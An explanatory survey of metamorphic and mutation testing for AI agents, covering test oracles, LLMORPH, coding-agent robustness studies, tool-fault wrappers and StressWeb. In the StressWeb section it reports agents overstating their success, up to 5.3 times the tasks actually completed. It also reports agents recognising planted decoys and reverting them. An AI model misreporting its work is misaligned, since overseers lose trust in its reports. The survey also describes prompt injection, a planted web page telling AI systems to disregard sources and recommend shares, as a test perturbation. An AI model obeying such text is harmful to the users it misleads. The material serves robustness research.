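# Metamorphic and mutation testing of AI agents that receive missing, contradictory or manipulative information

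## What metamorphic testing and mutation testing are

Metamorphic testing and mutation testing are two techniques for checking whether software works and whether its tests would detect a failure. In metamorphic testing, a tester runs a program on several related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be. In mutation testing, a tester plants small faults in a program and counts how many of them a set of tests detects. Software engineers developed both techniques long before today's language models, working on Fortran programs, search routines and equation solvers. AI agents are language models that work in steps, calling tools or searching and acting on what comes back. The techniques matter for agents because a single output often gives little sign that something went wrong, especially when somebody has left out, garbled or rigged the information the agent works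 from.

### The oracle problem

Testing a program means giving it an input and deciding whether it behaves correctly. That decision requires a *test oracle*, a way to tell whether an output is right, such as a formal specification, an earlier version of the program, or a person who reads the result. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define the "test oracle problem" as the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. They consider it a bottleneck for the whole field. Researchers have spent decades learning to generate test inputs automatically, but large numbers of inputs are of little use if a person must judge every result. Chen and Tse (2021) call a program non-testable when no oracle exists or when applying one takes too long.

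Even ordinary programs have this problem. When a route finder returns a path through a road network, anyone can check that the roads exist and connect, but checking that no shorter path exists means solving the routing problem again.

An agent's output is even harder to check. If a manager asks an agent to compare three suppliers and recommend one, two good reports might have almost no sentences in common, and might even recommend different suppliers for defensible reasons. Similarly, a travel plan can book the train first or the hotel first. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, lists agent planning, question answering and dialogue among the tasks that may have several acceptable outputs and no single ground truth. Comparing an agent's report word for word with a reference answer would reject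 good work. Human review is slow and expensive, and a reviewer can miss that the agent never opened the document its main figure is supposed to come from.

### Metamorphic testing

Chen and Tse illustrate the solution to this problem with a program that computes sines to 99 decimal places. The tester has no simple way to confirm its output for an angle of 1.234 radians. But sin(π − x) = sin(x) for every x, so the tester can run the program on both 1.234 and π − 1.234 and compare the outputs. If they differ by more than rounding error, the tester knows the program is faulty without knowing the sine of 1.234.

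The *source case* is the original input, and the *follow-up case* is an altered version of it. The *metamorphic relation* is the rule for how the outputs must relate, and a *violation* is a pair or group of runs whose outputs break that rule.

Agreement between the outputs proves much less than disagreement. A program that mistakenly returned twice the sine would satisfy this relation on every input. Barr and colleagues call an oracle complete if it accepts all correct behaviour, and sound if everything it accepts is correct. A metamorphic relation is a necessary property of the right answer, so it is complete but usually not sound, and they count it as a partial oracle. Adding relations helps; the identity sin(3x) = 3 sin(x) − 4 sin³(x), for example, would expose the doubled sine at almost any angle.

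Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) introduced the technique in *Metamorphic Testing*. They objected that testers set aside the tests a program passes, and proposed assuming that the program still has errors and building the next test from the last successful one. In one of their examples, a program solves three linear equations and returns (0, 0, 1/3), which the tester confirms is correct by substituting the values back into the equations. The tester then swaps the second and third equations, which cannot change the solution, but the program reports that no solution exists. The fault was in how the program chose the row to work from, and even a perfect check of the first output would have missed it.

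Another of their examples is a route finder. In a network without one-way roads, the shortest distance from a to b must equal the shortest distance from b to a. The paths may differ, since two can tie for shortest, so the relation covers only the length. Restricting the relation to part of the output also makes the technique usable on agents. A tester can require that the recommended supplier or the amount paid stay the same across two runs, and let the wording vary.

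Zheng and colleagues divide the procedure into four steps:

1. Generate one or more source cases, at random, from an existing dataset or from knowledge of the domain.
2. Transform them into follow-up cases as the relation prescribes.
3. Run the system on all of these inputs.
4. Check whether the outputs satisfy the relation.

They also give the general form. Let f be the function that the system implements, from a set of inputs X to a set of outputs Y. A metamorphic relation R covers n inputs, with n at least 2, together with their n outputs, so that R is a subset of Xⁿ × Yⁿ. The test passes when

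R(x₁, …, xₙ, f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

holds. The inputs x₁ to xₖ are source cases, for some k smaller than n, and the rest are follow-up cases. For the sine program n is 2, x₂ is π − x₁, and R requires f(x₁) = f(x₂).

One relation for the route finder has n = 3. If the path it returns from a to b passes through v, the tester asks for the shortest distances from a to v and from v to b, which must add up to the original distance. The tester can write these follow-up cases only after seeing the source output, which the definition allows. A relation also doesn't have to be an equation. For example, adding a price limit to a hotel search should return a subset of the earlier results.

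The formula assumes that f(x) has a single, fixed value, which is not true of language models. A model may answer the same request differently on two runs, and Zheng and colleagues note that this can happen even under settings meant to make it deterministic. A single violation is therefore weaker evidence of a fault in an agent than in a sine routine.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing runs the same tests on a system and on *mutants* of it, which are copies with one planted fault each. Testers make mutants by rule, for instance by replacing one arithmetic operator with another or by deleting a statement. A test *kills* a mutant when the mutant's behaviour on that test differs detectably from the original's. *Mutation 2000* (Offutt and Untch) traces mutation testing to a class term paper that Richard Lipton wrote in 1971. The usual reference is *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo,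 Lipton and Sayward, 1978).

Binary search makes a good example. It finds a number in a sorted list by looking at the middle entry and discarding the half that cannot contain the number. When the number is larger than the middle entry, the search should resume one place to the right of the middle. Chen and colleagues print a version with an error in that line, and the error serves just as well as a planted one:

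```
original:  BinSearch(x, A, mid+1, j)
mutant:    BinSearch(x, A, mid+2, j)
```

In the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, the middle entry is 15. A test that looks for 25 misses the fault because the original and the mutant both return position 6. A test that looks for 18 kills the mutant, because the original returns position 5 while the mutant skips that entry and returns "not found".

The search for 25 runs the faulty line but misses the fault. Offutt and Untch set out three conditions for a test to kill a mutant: the test must reach the changed statement, the statement must put the program into a wrong state, and the wrong state must carry through to the output. The search for 25 meets only the first two. It resumes from the wrong place, but the next middle entry happens to be the same as it would be without the fault, so the error disappears. A search for 4 goes left and never reaches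 the line. A tester who only recorded which lines the tests run would count the faulty line as checked by the search for 25, even though that search cannot reveal the fault.

Some mutants, called *equivalent mutants*, always give the same output as the original program, so no test can kill them. For example, further up in the same function, the program checks whether the middle entry is greater than x. Changing "greater than" to "greater than or equal to" makes no difference, because this check runs only after the program has found that the two are not equal. Testers leave equivalent mutants out of the *mutation score*, which is the share of killable mutants that a set of tests kills. If a tester makes 50 mutants, 5 of them equivalent, and the tests kill 36, the score is 36/45, or 0.8.

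It is hard to tell which 5 mutants are equivalent. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, proved that an automatic method for generating tests that kill every non-equivalent mutant would also decide whether a program and its variants are equivalent, which no procedure can do for most interesting classes of program. In practice, people identify many equivalent mutants by hand, which Offutt and Untch describe as tedious and error-prone. Any mistakes in this work make the mutation score less accurate.

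The case for checking whether tests catch such small faults rests on two hypotheses. The *competent programmer hypothesis* holds that programmers write programs that are correct or close to correct, so the faults worth looking for are small departures from the right program. The *coupling effect* holds that tests that uncover simple errors also uncover most of the complex ones. DeMillo and colleagues proposed the coupling effect in 1978, and Offutt and Untch cite empirical support from 1992 and theoretical support from 1995. That evidence concerns conventional code, which includes the code around a language model but not the model's weights. Nobody wrote the weights line by line, and a badly behaved model is not obviously one small edit away from a good one. Anyone who plants faults in an agent therefore has to argue separately that they resemble real ones.

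Mutation testing also does not solve the oracle problem. Comparing a mutant with the original requires no oracle, but in the standard procedure the tester must first confirm that the original's output is correct. Offutt and Untch say that the method measures the quality of the tests, and that testing the software is, strictly speaking, a side effect.

The two techniques therefore combine well. A metamorphic relation supplies a check that needs no known answer, and mutants show how much that check can catch. For example, if a planted fault doubles the output of the sine program, sin(π − x) = sin(x) still holds, which shows that this relation is too weak on its own. *Improving The Effectiveness of Automatically Generated Test Suites Using Metamorphic Testing* (2020) applies the idea to four classes of code, including a least-squares solver. It reports mutation scores for developer-written and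 tool-generated tests, and the increase in score from metamorphic testing.

### Altering the input and altering the system

Metamorphic testing checks a system by changing its input, and the tester suspects the system when the outputs disagree. Mutation testing changes the system to check its tests. Here agreement indicates a possible problem, because a mutant (the changed system) that behaves just like the original on every test either reveals a gap in the tests or is equivalent to the original.

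The literature uses these terms less consistently. Zheng and colleagues, for instance, describe a method that checks a chatbot's answers about bug reports by generating "mutated queries", but these queries are follow-up cases and the method is metamorphic testing. It is safer to use "mutant" only for an altered system and to call a rule for altering an input, such as deleting a document or adding a false one, a *perturbation operator*.

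### Agents and the information that reaches them

An agent's input needs careful definition because the agent works in a loop. The model receives a request and descriptions of the tools it may use, then produces either a final answer or a tool call, such as a web search or a database query. The *harness*, which is the code and prompts around the model, runs the tool, adds the response to the model's context, and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or the harness reaches its step limit.

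Most of the model's input may therefore arrive after the user has finished typing. Barr and colleagues define a stimulus to include the contents of database tables and inputs from other systems, as well as what the tester enters. For an agent, the request, the documents and the tool responses all count as input, and a tester can alter any of them.

A broken tool can be used in either metamorphic or mutation testing. Suppose a tester makes the agent's search tool return an error on every call. In metamorphic testing, the error is a degraded input, and the tester checks whether the agent reports the failure or invents results. In mutation testing, the error is a fault planted in the system of model, harness and tools, which makes that system a mutant, and the tester checks whether any existing test fails because of it. The tester has to say which experiment is under way before anyone can interpret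 the result.

A *degraded input* is a request, document or tool response that is incomplete, false, contradictory or manipulative. Suppose a user asks an agent what a company's revenue was last year, and the annual report gives it as €40 million.

**Missing information** is the absence of something the task requires. For example, the tester deletes the annual report from the agent's document store, and no other document contains the figure. The user's request can also leave out something necessary, such as the company's name.

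**Contradictory information** consists of statements that cannot all be true. The tester leaves the annual report in place and adds a news article that gives the same year's revenue as €55 million. A single false document can have a similar effect if it conflicts with what the model learned in training.

**Manipulative information** is content written to steer the agent, whether or not it states anything false. The tester adds a web page with a line telling AI systems to disregard other sources and recommend the company's shares. Security researchers call instructions hidden in material the agent reads *prompt injection*. Other manipulative content, such as a forged notice that the auditors have withdrawn the annual report, contains no instructions and relies on false authority or urgency.

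## Metamorphic tests on machine-learning models

Researchers ran metamorphic tests on trained models well before those models could call tools. DeepTest, published by Tian, Pei and colleagues in 2018, tests neural networks that steer cars. It alters road images, for example by adding rain or fog, and reports a fault if the steering angle changes by more than a set margin, because the road's curve is unchanged. It also selects images by neuron coverage, a measure of how much of the network a set of inputs activates.

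Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues applied the idea to language models in 2020 with CheckList. Its invariance tests make changes that should not affect the output, such as swapping one city for another in a customer's complaint when the model is judging sentiment. Its directional tests make changes that should move the output in a particular direction, so adding an angry sentence to the complaint should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. Zheng and colleagues credit CheckList with exposing basic failures in commercial language models.

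### LLMORPH

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran the largest experiment on language models, reported in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*. They reviewed 1,024 papers, found 44 that defined metamorphic relations for language tasks, and extracted 191 different relations. They built a tool, LLMORPH, that implements 36 of them, and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. These models date from 2023 and 2024 and are several generations old, so their violation rates are weak evidence about current models. The findings on false alarms should stay relevant for longer, because false alarms depend heavily on how the tester alters inputs and compares outputs.

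The tests covered four tasks: answering a question from a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, scoring sentiment, and naming the relation between two entities in a text. Each task had 1,000 source cases. Ordinary code produced the follow-up cases for 15 metamorphic relations, and Hermes 2 generated those for the other 21, which include paraphrasing. To compare free-text answers, LLMORPH turns each into a vector that represents its meaning and measures how similar the vectors are. A similarity above 0.8 counts as the same answer and one below 0.4 as a different answer.

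In an example from *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), GPT-4o received a passage stating that the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque, along with the question of what geological features glaciers form. The model correctly answered "unknown", since the passage describes where glaciers form and not what they create. After the LLMORPH tool added random spaces to the input, the model answered "cirque".

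On average, 18% of tests ended in a violation. GPT-4 had the lowest rate at 14%, followed by Llama 3 at 18% and Hermes 2 at 21%. The choice of relation mattered far more than the choice of model:

| Change to the input | What the output should do | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stay the same | 10% |
| Change capital letters | Stay the same | 10% |
| Add an irrelevant sentence at the end | Stay the same | 11% |
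| Paraphrase | Stay the same | 17% |
| Replace characters with random ones | Stay the same | 23% |
| Add a negation | Change | 27% |
| Remove keywords | Change | 39% |
| Swap two entities in a one-way relation, such as parent and child | Reverse | 80% |

Even when the input did not change, 10% of tests ended in a violation. This is the *baseline disagreement*, or how often repeated runs on the same input differ. Changing capital letters also produced violations in 10% of tests, so that result is poor evidence that capitals confuse these models. The average violation rate of 18% also looks much less alarming beside this baseline. These comparisons are rough because the mix of tasks differs somewhat between relations.

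### False alarms and missed errors

Three of the researchers checked more than 900 violations by hand, drawing equally from every combination of model, task and relation. They judged 62% to be real faults and 38% to be false alarms. The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

The way Cho and colleagues write a metamorphic relation shows where false alarms come from. They write it as an implication,

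Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)),

which means that if the inputs stand in the relation Rᵢ, the outputs must stand in the relation Rₒ. In one test, the misspelling relation turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?" The relation assumes a misspelling that leaves the question intact, and this one doesn't. Rᵢ is therefore false, and a different answer shows no fault in the model. Such bad alterations were the most common cause of false alarms.

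Other false alarms came from the comparison of outputs. In question answering, 31% of them arose because the similarity score failed to match "unknown" with another way of saying the same thing. The same problem may affect tests of agents on missing information, because the right response there is often *abstention*, declining to answer or act when the information is insufficient, and an agent can word that in many ways.

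Repeating the tests does not separate real faults from false alarms. The researchers reran about 99,000 violations nine more times each. Of these, 62% failed in at least six of the ten runs and 28% failed in all ten, so the researchers conclude that randomness is not a major concern. But among the violations they had checked by hand, 21% of the real faults and 23% of the false alarms failed every time. The figure rose to 46% for false alarms caused by a bad alteration, because rerunning a test does not fix a garbled question.

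The datasets included correct answers, so the study could also compare the relations with ordinary testing, which checks only the answer to the source case. In about 11% of tests, the source answer was correct but the outputs violated the relation. Ordinary testing missed these violations, most likely because the model answered the follow-up case incorrectly, though some of them must be false alarms. In about 27% of tests, the source answer was wrong but the outputs satisfied the relation.

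For question answering, the source answer was wrong according to the labels in 24% of tests, and only about one in eight of those tests violated the relation. Running many relations on the same question would catch more errors, but a mistake that the model repeats can still pass, as the doubled sine did. Zheng and colleagues describe the same weakness in methods that look for invented facts by rephrasing a question and checking whether the answer changes.

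Metamorphic tests can help detect changes in a system even when many of the violations they report are false alarms. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, suggests rerunning the same relations whenever the model or the prompt changes and checking whether the violation rate moves. If the false alarms stay roughly constant, a jump in the rate still suggests a real change in how the system behaves. It does not show where the fault is, however, because a language model's fault may lie in its weights, whereas a failing test in ordinary software usually leads to a particular piece of code.

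### Reworded reasoning problems

de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, tested seven open models from 2025: DeepSeek-R1 and two sizes each of Qwen3, gpt-oss and Hermes. Despite the paper's title, the models did not act as agents: each received a problem in physics, economics or another technical subject and wrote one reply. The researchers put 19 such problems through eight transformations. They left the problem unchanged, paraphrased it, reordered its facts, lengthened it, shortened it, framed it as an academic exercise, framed it as a business task, or added a contrast with another scenario or a common misconception.

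They scored a reply by how similar its text was to a reference solution, again using vectors. If s* is the reference and M(p) the model's reply to problem p, the effect of a transformation τ is

Δ = Score(M(τ(p)), s*) − Score(M(p), s*).

A reply counted as stable if Δ lay between −0.05 and 0.05. The smaller Qwen3 model had the highest share of stable replies (79.6%) and the smaller gpt-oss model the lowest (27.0%). Adding the contrast lowered every model's average score, by between 0.088 and 0.449. The researchers acknowledge that this transformation does not strictly preserve meaning and include it as a stress test, so the drop is not clear evidence that the models violated the metamorphic relation.

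The paper also reports that larger models tend to be less stable than smaller ones of the same family, but its figures support this only for Qwen3, where the larger model scored 69.7%. In the gpt-oss family, the larger model was far more stable, at 64.5%. In the Hermes family, the larger model had more stable replies but a bigger average change in score, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

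With 19 problems and eight transformations, each percentage is based on 152 replies. The gap between the two Qwen3 models is 15 replies, fewer than the 16 variants of two problems. Each model answered each variant only once, with a setting that makes its output vary, so a score may have changed even without the rewording. Similarity to a reference text is a weak check on a calculation, because a reply can copy every step and still get the final number wrong. The study shows that some models' replies vary much more than others', as with Qwen3 and gpt-oss, but it is too small to rank models with similar scores or to establish how often rewording leads to a wrong answer.

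### Retrieval and dialogue

In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a system searches a collection for relevant passages, and a language model then answers from them. Either stage can fail, and researchers have written metamorphic relations for both.

MeTMaP tests the search, which in many such systems finds passages by vector similarity. Its metamorphic relation is that texts should match if and only if they have the same meaning. The tester builds groups of three sentences by changing words or sentence structure. For example, "the drug lowers blood pressure" should match "patients' blood pressure falls on this drug" more closely than it matches "the drug raises blood pressure", although the last sentence shares more words with the first. According to Zheng and colleagues, MeTMaP found widespread false matches, with similar structure often outweighing similar meaning. An agent that searches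 this way can therefore receive a document that contradicts what it was looking for.

MetaRAG tests an answer by splitting it into single claims, rewriting each one with synonyms and with antonyms, and comparing the rewritten claims with the retrieved passages. The passages should support the synonym version and contradict the antonym version. If they don't, the original claim probably has no basis in them, and MetaRAG can mark the part of the answer that contains it. But the method assumes the retrieved passages are correct. If a company's revenue was €40 million and the search returns only an article that gives it as €55 million, the answer "€55 million" passes.

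The retrieval component can also cause a metamorphic relation to fail when the request changes. Zheng and colleagues report that in one fairness study of retrieval systems, small changes to demographic details caused up to a third of the relations to fail, and that the retrieval component can introduce or amplify bias.

MORTAR applies metamorphic testing to multi-turn conversations by shuffling, removing or repeating whole rounds of dialogue. Some of these changes preserve the context that a later question depends on, so the answer should stay the same, while others alter that context. For example, if a user gives a budget in round two and asks for a hotel in round five, deleting round two should affect the recommendation. MORTAR's main contribution is to test this dependence on context without using a second language model to judge the answers, which avoids that model's biases.

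### Coding agents

A coding agent receives a code repository and a description of a bug it has to fix. The tester rewrites the repository without changing what the program does, for example by renaming variables or swapping the branches of an if-statement. The agent should fix the bug as often as before. The researchers check each fix with the project's own tests, so they don't have to compare two free-text answers.

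In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran four models, each in two harnesses, on 54 tasks from two benchmarks, for a total of 16 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. For each task in each combination, they ran the agent 20 times on the original repository and once on each of 20 rewritten versions.

They had a statistical reason for using each version only once. Suppose a tester can afford R runs on rewritten code and divides them into K runs per version. Let σ² be how much the agent's chance of success varies between versions, and ν the average random variation between runs on the same version. The variance of the estimated success rate is then

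(Kσ² + ν) / R,

which is smallest when K is 1. A run on a new version samples both kinds of variation, while a repeat on an old version samples only the agent's randomness.

The success rate fell in 13 of the 16 combinations, significantly in 6. The largest drop was 6.7 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.5 in the simpler harness, and three tasks accounted for about two-thirds of it. The harness mattered as much as the model. On one benchmark, Qwen 3.6 lost 0.2 points in the simpler harness and 5.5 in the other. The rewritten code also raised costs, by as much as 22.9%, even among successful runs.

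Two of the 14 kinds of rewriting planted decoys, which are pieces of dead code containing a term from the bug description, so that they turn up when the agent searches for that term. In one run, decoys led Claude Opus 4.5 away from the relevant code. In another, an agent based on MiniMax M2.5 saw in the commit history that the latest commit had added the strange code, and reverted it. When there were many decoys, agents did this often enough that the researchers had to limit the number. Testers who plant misleading material in any agent's sources have the same difficulty, because an agent that recognises the test is no longer solving the intended problem.

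The Delft master's thesis *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?* (Drăgoi, 2026) found less of an effect. Drăgoi ran Claude Code and Codex on 25 Java tasks, ten times per version, first with about 900 identifiers renamed per task and then with the code also restructured and its methods reordered. None of the versions changed the average score significantly. Claude Code's rose by 1.6 to 2.6 points, while Codex's moved between −0.3 and +1.3. A single task's score typically varied more than that between identical runs, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points for Claude Code and 10.6 for Codex.

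A non-significant difference does not prove that two versions are equivalent, so Drăgoi tested for equivalence too. The scores on the original and rewritten code were within 2.5 points of each other for 19 of 25 tasks with Claude Code and 13 of 24 with Codex. The results for the other tasks were inconclusive. Running the agents cost about $1,200, and the experiment took over 570 hours of computing time.

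The two studies measure success differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Mahmud and colleagues count a task as solved only if the fix passes every required test. Drăgoi scores the share of tests that pass. Most tasks have 100 to 400 tests, so a fix that fails the few that matter can still score above 95%. Drăgoi's measure could easily miss a drop like the one Mahmud and colleagues reported.

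Neither study found losses nearly as large as those in earlier work on models without tools. Drăgoi cites an experiment on program repair in which seven models lost between 4.1% and 16.0% after similar rewriting, and another in which Gemini 3's accuracy at predicting a program's output fell by up to 70%. The thesis suggests that agents do better because they can run the code and correct their mistakes. This is plausible, but the experiments' tasks and models differ too much to isolate the effect of the tools.

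### Wording and evidence

Most of this research changes how something is expressed without changing the facts. Zheng and colleagues classify 93 studies by purpose and application, not by what each one alters, but their descriptions leave little doubt that most fit this pattern. Seventy of the studies test language models or systems built on them. The usual alterations are typos, synonyms, paraphrases, reordered options, swapped names and demographic details, and code rewritten to do the same thing. The metamorphic relation nearly always requires the output to stay the same.

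Only a few of the studies change the information the system relies on. One alters numbers and logical operators in a program and checks whether the model's interpretation of the code changes accordingly. Another changes what a program does and checks whether the model's summary changes too. ASSURE, a framework for testing AI browser extensions, manipulates hidden text on web pages, and ReliabilityBench includes tools that fail. Zheng and colleagues conclude that current methods for testing dialogue systems and agents are largely limited to single turns or superficial changes to text.

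Of the 191 relations that Cho and colleagues collected, six of those specific to question answering alter the passage that contains the answer. Five of these change capital letters, reverse the order of the sentences, or add or remove irrelevant sentences. Only the sixth changes a fact, by replacing a number in the passage, and it requires the answer to stay the same except for that number. None of the six deletes the sentence that holds the answer or adds one that contradicts it.

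Relations about evidence are harder to get right than relations about paraphrase, because a paraphrase should preserve the answer to any question, while the effect of removing evidence depends on what remains. When LLMORPH removed keywords, the output did not change in 39% of tests, but some of those answers may have been correct because the remaining text still supported them. Likewise, a tester who deletes a company's annual report can expect the agent to stop giving the revenue figure only after checking that no other document contains it.

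## How to degrade what an agent receives

A tester can keep a company's revenue figure from an agent by deleting the annual report from the document collection, making the search engine skip it, making the tool that opens documents return an error, or blanking out the figure on a web page. The user's question is the same in each case, but the agent gets different information about what is missing. If the report is gone, the agent has no sign that it ever existed, whereas an error message shows that there is something to look for. A perturbation operator therefore has to specify where it acts as well as what it changes.

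### The user's request

Testers who alter the request keep the tools, documents and starting data fixed. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) uses synonyms, paraphrases and reorderings, as well as requests in which the user corrects a mistake partway through or writes "tomorrow" instead of a date such as 15 January. The end state should stay the same, but if the agent doesn't know that today is 14 January, writing "tomorrow" accidentally removes information it needs for the task.

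Testers can also remove details from a task. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) gave agents vague versions of 25 tasks and kept the precise versions for the language model that judged the results. A judge with the precise version may mark an agent down for a choice that the vague version left open.

In many experiments a second language model plays the user. This makes the request harder to control, because the simulated user may volunteer the missing detail in one run and not in the next. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) tests noise in the user's messages separately from noise in tool responses. It gives this lack of control as a possible reason why agents seemed less sensitive to noise in the user's messages.

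### Tool responses

To alter tool responses, the tester puts a wrapper between the agent and its tools, and leaves both unchanged. Gupta and Iannillo and colleagues describe wrappers that work in much the same way:

1. Intercept the agent's call and read the tool's name and arguments.
2. Draw a fault, or no fault, from a *fault profile*, which lists the possible faults and their probabilities.
3. If there is no fault, run the tool and pass on its response. If the fault is an error, return an error message without running the tool. If the fault affects content, run the tool and alter its response before passing it on.
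4. Log the call, the fault and the response that the agent received.

The agent must not be able to read the log, and neither should any fault detector under test. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes a setup that keeps such a log in a separate file for this reason.

The tester also has to decide what happens to the data behind the tool. Suppose the agent calls a payment tool and receives a timeout error. If the wrapper never ran the tool, the agent should try again, but if the payment went through before the error, a second attempt pays twice. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) corrupts only the value that the agent sees and leaves the underlying data as a successful call would. One test in *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does the opposite by blocking a change to a flight booking while letting the tool report success.

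Iannillo and colleagues based their fault profile on 57,240 discussion threads from open-source tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Explicit errors make up 71% of the profile, wrong or malformed content 19%, and delays or missing responses 10%. These shares may differ from those of the faults that actually occur, because people are more likely to report a fault that recurs than one that disappears after a minute.

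### Temporary and lasting faults

Retrying fixes only some faults. Gupta classes a brief timeout as fixable this way and a suspended account as lasting. An agent should therefore try again after a timeout, but find another tool or tell the user after a suspension.

A fault can last across calls only if the wrapper keeps a record of it. Gupta's published algorithm draws again at every call, so an account that was suspended on one call could work on the next. The wrapper by Iannillo and colleagues records what it drew. A permanent fault affects every later call, a transient fault affects one call, and an intermittent fault comes and goes.

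Random faults also make it hard to compare agents. If each call fails with probability p, an agent that makes n calls meets at least one fault with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each call independently has a 0.2 probability (p) of a fault, an agent has a 36% chance of meeting at least one fault in two calls and a 67% chance in five. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) notes that longer tasks are more exposed for this reason. Agents that double-check their work are also more exposed, because they make more calls. Iannillo and colleagues tested three harnesses, and runs met an average of 8.6 faults in one and 1.8 in another. Using the same random seed for every agent doesn't remove this difference in exposure, because the draws still depend on how many calls each agent makes.

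### Fault plans in ToolMisuseBench

The alternative is a *fault plan*, which sets the faults for each task in advance. *ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) gives each of 6,800 simulated tasks its own plan. The tasks involve database records, document retrieval, files and scheduling. Each task also has an instruction, descriptions of the tools, starting data, success criteria, and limits on steps, calls and retries.

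A fault plan specifies what triggers a fault, which can be a call to a particular tool, the nth call, a pattern in the arguments, or a seeded random draw. For example, a plan might make the second call to the calendar tool time out. Besides timeouts, the faults are rate limits, authorization failures, changes to a tool's interface, and error messages rewritten to be harder to interpret. A developer who changes the agent's retry rule can rerun the same tasks with the same plans to see what difference the change makes. If the agent contains a language model, results can still vary between runs because of the model's own randomness.

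Sigdel and Baral tested three scripted programs, not language models, on 1,000 of the tasks. Each completed 25%. They completed about half of the tasks with timeouts or changed interfaces and none of those with rate limits or authorization failures, so the overall 25% depends heavily on how many tasks of each type the benchmark contains. Two of the programs could repair some bad calls, which raised their recovery rate after timeouts from 0% to 50%, but they completed almost exactly as many of these tasks as the program without repair. Raising the limit on tool calls from 4 to 32 made no difference, since the programs made only about three calls per task.

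### Documents and search engines

When an agent searches a document collection, the tester adds, deletes or rewrites documents without changing the request or the search method. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) measured the effect of deleting a single passage, using an agent that searched Wikipedia to answer multi-step questions. They removed each passage the agent had read from the search results, one at a time, and reran the agent from that point.

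To answer one question, an agent had to find the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. Its first search returned a passage that named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. The agent needed her name for the next search, so it could not find the answer without that passage. In 36% of 23,322 deletions, the agent did worse overall even though the deleted passage, on its own, did not help a model answer the question. Some of these effects may be chance, because the researchers reduced the agent's randomness but could not remove it. Still, a tester who deletes only the documents that contain the answer will miss many others that affect the agent's performance.

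Deleting a passage from one list of results is also weaker than deleting it from the collection, because a later search could still find the passage. A tester who adds a false document has to make sure the agent sees it. The search tool in this experiment ranked 50 passages and showed the agent only the top 10, so a false passage in twentieth place would have had no effect.

The tester can instead alter the search query and leave every document in place. In *RE-Searcher*, Fu, Mei and colleagues (2025) removed, added or replaced one word in the agent's first query before it reached the search engine. These small changes often led to very different results. The researchers counted the questions that the agent answered correctly before the change but incorrectly after it.

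That count includes answers that would change between ordinary runs anyway. An agent based on GPT-4o answered 8.3% of the questions correctly in only one of two ordinary runs. About half of these, or 4% of all questions, should go from right to wrong by chance. A live search engine adds further noise because its index and ranking can change between runs. Searching a local copy of the collection avoids this.

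### Web pages and StressWeb

Agents that use a browser depend on a page's appearance, its underlying code and how it responds to clicks. For *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) built ten websites, including a shop, an email service and a calendar, so that nothing would change between runs except what they altered. They gave agents 149 tasks, with the same instructions, on the original sites and on six altered versions.

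Two of the alterations affect what the agent perceives, two affect what its actions mean, and two affect whether its actions work. Scripts checked the page for milestones, such as a correctly completed form. These are the averages for eight models, along with the number of steps that computer science graduate students needed:

| Version of the site | What it affects | Milestones reached | Steps, agents | Steps, people |
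|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 54% | 62 | 7.0 |
| Redundant code and decoy elements | Perception | 50% | 64 | 7.0 |
| Rotated, resized or shifted elements | Perception | 46% | 64 | 7.0 |
| Clicks and typing fail at random | Execution | 46% | 67 | 10.3 |
| Pop-up windows | Execution | 43% | 73 | 9.7 |
| Some buttons need a double click, with a notice | Meaning of actions | 31% | 87 | 7.8 |
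| Some buttons need a double click, no notice | Meaning of actions | 26% | 91 | 7.7 |

The double click caused by far the largest drop, even when the page explained it. More than 96% of the runs on these versions included the same action at least twice in a row, compared with 58% on the original sites, and one agent repeated an action 92 times. Since every run stopped after 100 steps, many agents must have run out of steps before finishing. Agents also overstated their success, in the worst case reporting 5.3 times as many completed tasks as they had completed.

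The models are from 2025, so current agents may do much better. The ranking of the alterations is more informative than the scores, but it depends on how strong Bai and colleagues made each alteration. Comparing a 35% failure rate with a particular amount of rotation cannot show whether agents generally cope better with failed clicks or with untidy pages.

### Checking the alteration itself

An alteration that is too strong can easily produce a different fault from the one intended. Iannillo and colleagues delayed some responses by 30 seconds because the connection timed out after 60, and a delay past that limit would have become a missing response. To make a response incorrect, they replaced about a third of its words. Replacing nearly all of them would usually have left text that the software could not parse.

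Testers also need to take care when creating contradictions, because two different values can both be correct. He et al. point out that the price on an old order need not match the current price in the shop's catalogue. Changing one of these prices therefore doesn't create a contradiction, and an agent that ignores the difference hasn't made a mistake.

Kraishan ran an automatic check on every task before collecting data. It confirmed that unaltered runs contained no faults, that each fault occurred exactly once and no earlier than planned, and that corrupting a value kept its type and left the underlying data unchanged. Iannillo and colleagues ran their wrapper with all faults turned off to see whether the wrapper affected the agents, and found no significant difference in scores.

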